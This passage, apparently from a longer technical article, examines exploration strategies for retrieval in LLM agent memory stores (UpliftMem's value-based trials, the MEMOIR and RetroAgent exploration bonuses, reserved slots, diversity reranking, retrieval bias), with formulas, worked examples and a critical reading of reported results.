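It chooses them by their expected value for later decisions. Suppose the scorer predicts that one set is better than another by μ, and that a trial would typically move this estimate by s (more precisely, s is the standard deviation of the expected change). If errors follow a bell curve, the trial is worth

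value = s · φ(|μ|/s) − |μ| · Φ(−|μ|/s)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the share of the curve below it. A trial has value only if it might reverse the choice between the two sets.

If μ = 0.1 and s = 0.2, the trial is worth 0.040. If μ = 0.5 and s = 0.4, the trial would give the scorer more information, but it is worth only 0.020 because the result is unlikely to change which set the retriever ranks higher. UpliftMem adds up a trial's value over all the comparisons it would inform and runs the trial only if the total exceeds a threshold, 0.1 by default. A trial worth 0.040 per comparison would therefore run only if it informed at least three comparisons.

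Liang and colleagues tested the method on MemSyco-Bench, a set of questions about earlier conversations in which a stored memory can mislead the model. The table shows accuracy on the three kinds of question that test whether the model knows when to rely on memory, averaged over five memory stores. The stores stayed fixed, so only the choice of memories differed.

| Retrieval method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
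|---|---|---|
| The memory system's own | 41.7% | 44.4% |
| Scorer with initial training only | 49.6% | 48.8% |
| Further training with random trials | 55.9% | 54.9% |
| Further training with trials chosen by value | 66.5% | 68.8% |

Choosing trials by value scored 10.6 and 13.9 points higher than choosing the same number at random. This comparison doesn't show how much the trials themselves add. The version without trials stopped after initial training, so it also missed all later training on ordinary results. A fairer control would continue that training without any trials.

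The advantage over random trials was smaller on most other tasks. On household tasks in familiar rooms, it was 10.8 points with the smaller model and 8.6 with the larger. On shopping tasks, it was 4.0 and 0.4 points, and on programming tasks, it was about two points with either model. Success rates typically varied by two to three points between training runs, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

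Random trials may also catch up as their number grows. In a separate test on household tasks, the value-based method had solved 72.1% of the familiar tasks after 50 trials, and random choice had solved 66.4%. After 200 trials, the figures were 84.3% and 81.4%. A task counted as solved if any version of the retriever up to that point had solved it, which favors methods whose versions differ from each other. For programming tasks, the researchers also reported results for the final version alone, which solved 37.7% with value-based trials and 33.3% with random ones.

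The formula also depends on assumptions about uncertainty. When the researchers assumed equal uncertainty in every direction of the scorer's internal representation, the initial ranking of possible trials on household tasks was partly reversed (its correlation with the original ranking was −0.51). The two final selections still shared about three quarters of their trials, because the method recalculates the values after each choice. The researchers did not test whether the selections made under this assumption would have produced a less accurate retriever.

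Another limit is that UpliftMem considers only the 50 memories most similar to the task. It can test a memory that the scorer underrates, but not one that similarity search always ranks 51st or lower.

### A bonus for rarely used entries

A simpler way to explore is to add a bonus to the score of rarely used entries. This idea comes from bandit problems, where an upper-confidence rule scores each option by its average result plus a bonus for uncertainty. The rule picks an option that is known to be good or could still turn out to be. The bonus shrinks with each use, so an option that performs poorly soon falls in the ranking.

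*MEMOIR* describes a memory system that adds the following bonus to an entry's retrieval score:

bonus = 0.05 · √( ln(1 + t) / (1 + n) )

Here t is the number of queries so far and n is the number of times the system has retrieved the entry. After 1,000 queries, an entry that has never been retrieved gets a bonus of about 0.131, while an entry retrieved 99 times gets about 0.013. If the system retrieves the first entry and it contributes nothing to the answer, its importance stays the same and its bonus falls to 0.093.

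The bonus is small compared with the rest of the score. Similarity ranges from 0 to 1, and the highest possible importance roughly doubles an entry's similarity. If two entries both have a similarity of 0.5, the one with full importance scores 0.5 higher. An unused entry would need about 10⁴³ queries to earn a bonus of 0.5, because the logarithm grows so slowly. At this weight, the bonus can change which entry is retrieved when scores are close, but it can't guarantee that every entry gets tried.

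An entry's importance in this system depends on how many of its words appear in the answer, and it never falls. The test used 1,905 questions about the ten long conversations in LoCoMo. It measured recall, the share of relevant memories that ranked in the top five. Without importance updates or a bonus, recall was 58.8%.

| Addition to the retriever | Gain in recall (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
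| Usage credit without the bonus | 0.42 | −0.12 to 0.96 |
| Usage credit with the bonus | 1.13 | 0.21 to 2.05 |
| The same, with credit only for confident answers | 1.50 | 0.41 to 2.59 |
| The same, with credit based on the correct answers | 1.84 | 0.52 to 3.16 |

Usage credit alone brought no statistically significant gain. Adding the exploration bonus did, but this doesn't establish that the bonus helped. The two versions differ by only 0.71 points, their intervals overlap widely, and the researchers did not test the difference directly. They also didn't report a version with the bonus alone, so the benefit of exploration by itself is unknown.

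The choice of feedback mattered about as much as the bonus. *MEMOIR* warns that when the model is confidently wrong, the system may credit irrelevant memories. Exploration then gives more entries unreliable grades, which helps only if a new entry's grade is less misleading than the old one's.

### A much larger bonus

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, use a similar rule with a weight of 1.0 instead of 0.05. Their agent writes a lesson after each attempt, and the retriever first discards lessons whose similarity to the current task is below 0.4. It scores the rest by a weighted average of similarity and

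usefulness + √( ln N / n )

where N is the total number of retrievals and n, which is at least 1, is the number for this lesson. Usefulness starts at 0.5 and follows the same update rule as Q in MemRL.

After 1,000 retrievals in total, a lesson the agent has retrieved once gets a bonus of 2.6. The bonus exceeds the full range of the usefulness score, which is 1, until about the lesson's seventh retrieval. A new lesson therefore outranks a proven one of similar relevance, and the agent tries most of the relevant lessons before it settles on any. The retrieval counts fit this pattern, since the agent retrieved most lessons about five times each with the bonus but retrieved many of them more than 15 times with similarity alone.

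The table shows success on simulated shopping tasks with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over three training runs. The second number is the standard deviation between runs.

| Retrieval rule | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 74.7% ± 2.7 |
| Similarity | 70.1% ± 5.5 |
| Similarity and usefulness | 69.5% ± 8.7 |
| Similarity, usefulness and bonus | 78.6% ± 1.6 |

Ranking memories by past success did no better than ranking by similarity alone, and both versions averaged below the agent without memory. Adding the bonus raised success by 9.1 points, but with only three runs, the standard error of this difference is about 5.1 points, so the gain is uncertain.

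RetroAgent also updates its weights during training, unlike most agents with a memory. Better retrieval can therefore help by giving the model more varied attempts to learn from, even if the lessons in the store are no better tested. Much of the benefit seems to end up in the weights. When Zhang and colleagues removed the memory after training, the success rates of the two versions of the full system fell only from 78.9% to 76.8% and from 82.3% to 77.1%.

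During training, the agent used memory in half of its attempts at each task. In a preliminary test with a simpler retrieval rule, the success rate was 75.3% with this design and 72.9% when every attempt used memory. The difference is within the variation between runs, but the design is still useful because the attempts without memory show what the agent can do alone.

The researchers also measured behaviour directly, with a score that estimates how many distinct kinds of attempt a collection contains. Among successful attempts, the score was 1.85 for the baseline agent and 2.13 for the agent that used memory with the bonus. This is some of the only evidence that exploring a memory store can broaden what an agent does. But the baseline also appears to have lacked another change to the training method, so the bonus may not explain the whole difference.

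### Reserved slots and varied lists

Large video platforms have tested exploration on real users. *Online Matching* (2023) describes a system on YouTube that explores new and rarely shown videos, because the ordinary feedback loop favours videos that are already successful. The system updates its estimates in real time, so it can stop showing a poor video sooner.

Another method is to reserve a place in the list for rarely retrieved memories. In *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023), a platform with billions of users gave fresh content its own slot for a month. More of the catalogue reached an audience, creators uploaded more, and users watched more new content. Short-term engagement fell slightly.

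*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) reports a three-month study on one of the largest short-video platforms. The researchers divided both users and videos between the groups to keep the exploring group's discoveries from spreading to the control group. Exploration gave new and less popular videos more exposure, and this change in the catalogue improved users' long-term experience.

Exploration makes results worse at first and improves them only after the system has learned which neglected items are good and started to use them. A developer who compared an agent that explores with one that doesn't after only a week might see just the worse results.

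An agent could reserve a slot too, by filling one of the five places in its context with a randomly chosen entry. If 200 entries are eligible, each gets the slot about once every 200 tasks. Giving every entry a dozen trials would then take about 2,400 tasks, so choosing trials by their value is attractive. But random choice gives each entry a known probability of appearing, so propensity weighting can correct the log afterwards. MEMOIR's and RetroAgent's bonuses don't allow this correction, because they change which entry ranks first but leave the ranking deterministic.

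Recommenders also use diversity reranking, which varies the items within one list. The usual method picks items one at a time and lowers the score of any item that resembles those already picked. Suppose a retriever has picked an entry with a score of 0.80. The next candidates are a copy of it with a score of 0.79 and a different entry with a score of 0.75, whose similarity to the first is 0.3. With a penalty of 0.1 times the similarity, the copy drops to 0.69 and the different entry to 0.72, so the different entry takes second place. With a penalty of 0.05 times the similarity, the copy takes second place, by 0.740 to 0.735.

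*MEMOIR* includes such a penalty but gives its weight as 0.05 in one place and 0.1 in another, so it is unclear how strongly the tested system favoured variety. Whatever the weight, diversity reranking doesn't ensure that neglected entries get tried, because an agent could retrieve the same five very different entries for every task of a given kind.

### What a bad trial costs

A viewer can skip a bad video after a few seconds, but an agent reads everything in its context, and a bad entry can change the whole outcome, as when the shopping agent buys the $89 backpack. If the agent tests a memory during a task someone is waiting on, that person bears the consequences.

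The bandit calculations assumed that each trial of a worse entry reduces the expected number of successes by less than one. This is reasonable for a coding agent whose tests catch most mistakes before anyone uses the program. For an agent that sends emails or moves money, one bad entry could do more harm than many good entries could make up for, so a rule that compares average success rates would explore too much.

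Trials can often be run where mistakes do no harm. UpliftMem runs its trials only during training, and afterwards it always returns the highest-rated set it finds. A developer could also replay finished tasks on a copy of the agent with a neglected entry added to its context. This works well for programming or for questions with known answers, but a replay can't show how a real customer would have replied to a different email.

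Even safe trials take computation. For every 400 training tasks, UpliftMem may need 400 runs with memory, 400 without and up to 300 trials, in addition to the runs that test new memories before it stores them. A penalty on each trial limits how many it runs. At the default penalty, the method ran about 45% of the trials it was allowed on household tasks, 12% on shopping and 74% on programming.

Results from training may also stop applying when the agent's work changes. Liang and colleagues trained the scorer for Qwen3-4B on four of the five kinds of question in MemSyco-Bench and tested it on the fifth, holding out each kind in turn. Compared with a scorer trained on all five, accuracy fell by 20.3 points for questions about whether a memory applies in a new context, and by 0.4 to 5.5 points for the other four kinds.

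The value of a memory also depends on the model that uses it. When the scorer trained with Qwen3-4B chose memories for Qwen3-8B, success on familiar household tasks fell by 12.9 points. Using the larger model's scorer for the smaller model raised success by 4.3 points. A developer who replaces an agent's model may therefore need to repeat some of the trials, even if the store hasn't changed.

These results suggest doing most exploration in training or on copies, and allowing a little on real tasks where errors do little harm and are easy to reverse. A system that never explores after training cannot correct bad ratings of new and neglected memories.

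### When the store has nothing better to offer

Exploration can find a good entry only if the store contains one. *Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management* examines this limit for two agents that run a simulated mobile network. One agent reduces radio bandwidth to save energy, and the other raises processor speed to keep delays short. Both read the same store of past configurations and results.

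Records of failure are especially useful to these agents. A configuration that worked may have used far more bandwidth than necessary, and only configurations that failed with less bandwidth show how much is needed. If the retriever favours successes, the agents rarely see evidence of that limit. The researchers argue that the problem then grows, because the configurations the agents choose also determine which failures the store records.

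They define a Retrieval Bias Index that measures how far retrieved records differ from a representative sample. To reduce it, they raise the scores of failures. When the chance of retrieval is proportional to e^score, adding δ to a record's score multiplies its weight by e^δ. Suppose a store has kept 90% of successes but only 30% of failures. Setting δ to ln 3, or about 1.1, triples the weight of each failure, which makes up for the difference. This works only if the store has kept some failures.

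The method made the index 12.7 times smaller than in a store that favours recent records. A large reduction is unsurprising, since the researchers designed the method to reduce this index. The effect on the network matters more. The researchers prove that retrieval bias adds at most √(B/2) to the rate at which delays exceed the agreed limit, where B is the index. The reduction in B therefore makes this bound about 3.6 times smaller. The method also came closest of six memory designs to the calculated best compromise between the two agents.

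The same limit applies when every entry is wrong. If a store contains a hundred false figures for a company's revenue, an exploration bonus makes the agent try one after another. With reliable feedback, the agent can learn that they all fail. A retriever like UpliftMem's can then return nothing, because an empty set is always one of its options. This keeps the agent from using the false figures but doesn't supply the correct one. If the agent grades itself and accepts the figures as correct, it loses even that protection, so the store needs an independent check or new information from outside.

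Similar entries cause a different problem, because a bonus based on each entry's count gives every one its own trials. Giving ten trials to each of a hundred paraphrases of one lesson would take 1,000 tasks and test only one idea.

Counting trials by lesson instead of by entry would avoid this waste. *MEMOIR* does something similar: a merged entry inherits the highest retrieval count among the originals, so it doesn't start again with a full bonus. But the system merges cautiously, and 100 merges reduced the size of the active stores by only 1.42%.

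Neither change adds a second idea to the store. To add one, the agent has to try something its memories don't suggest, for example by attempting some tasks without memory or by choosing actions it has never taken. UpliftMem can write new memories from such experience, and it tests each one alone on the task it came from before storing it. A memory that passes has helped at least once, but the agent has to try it on other tasks to learn whether it helps there too.
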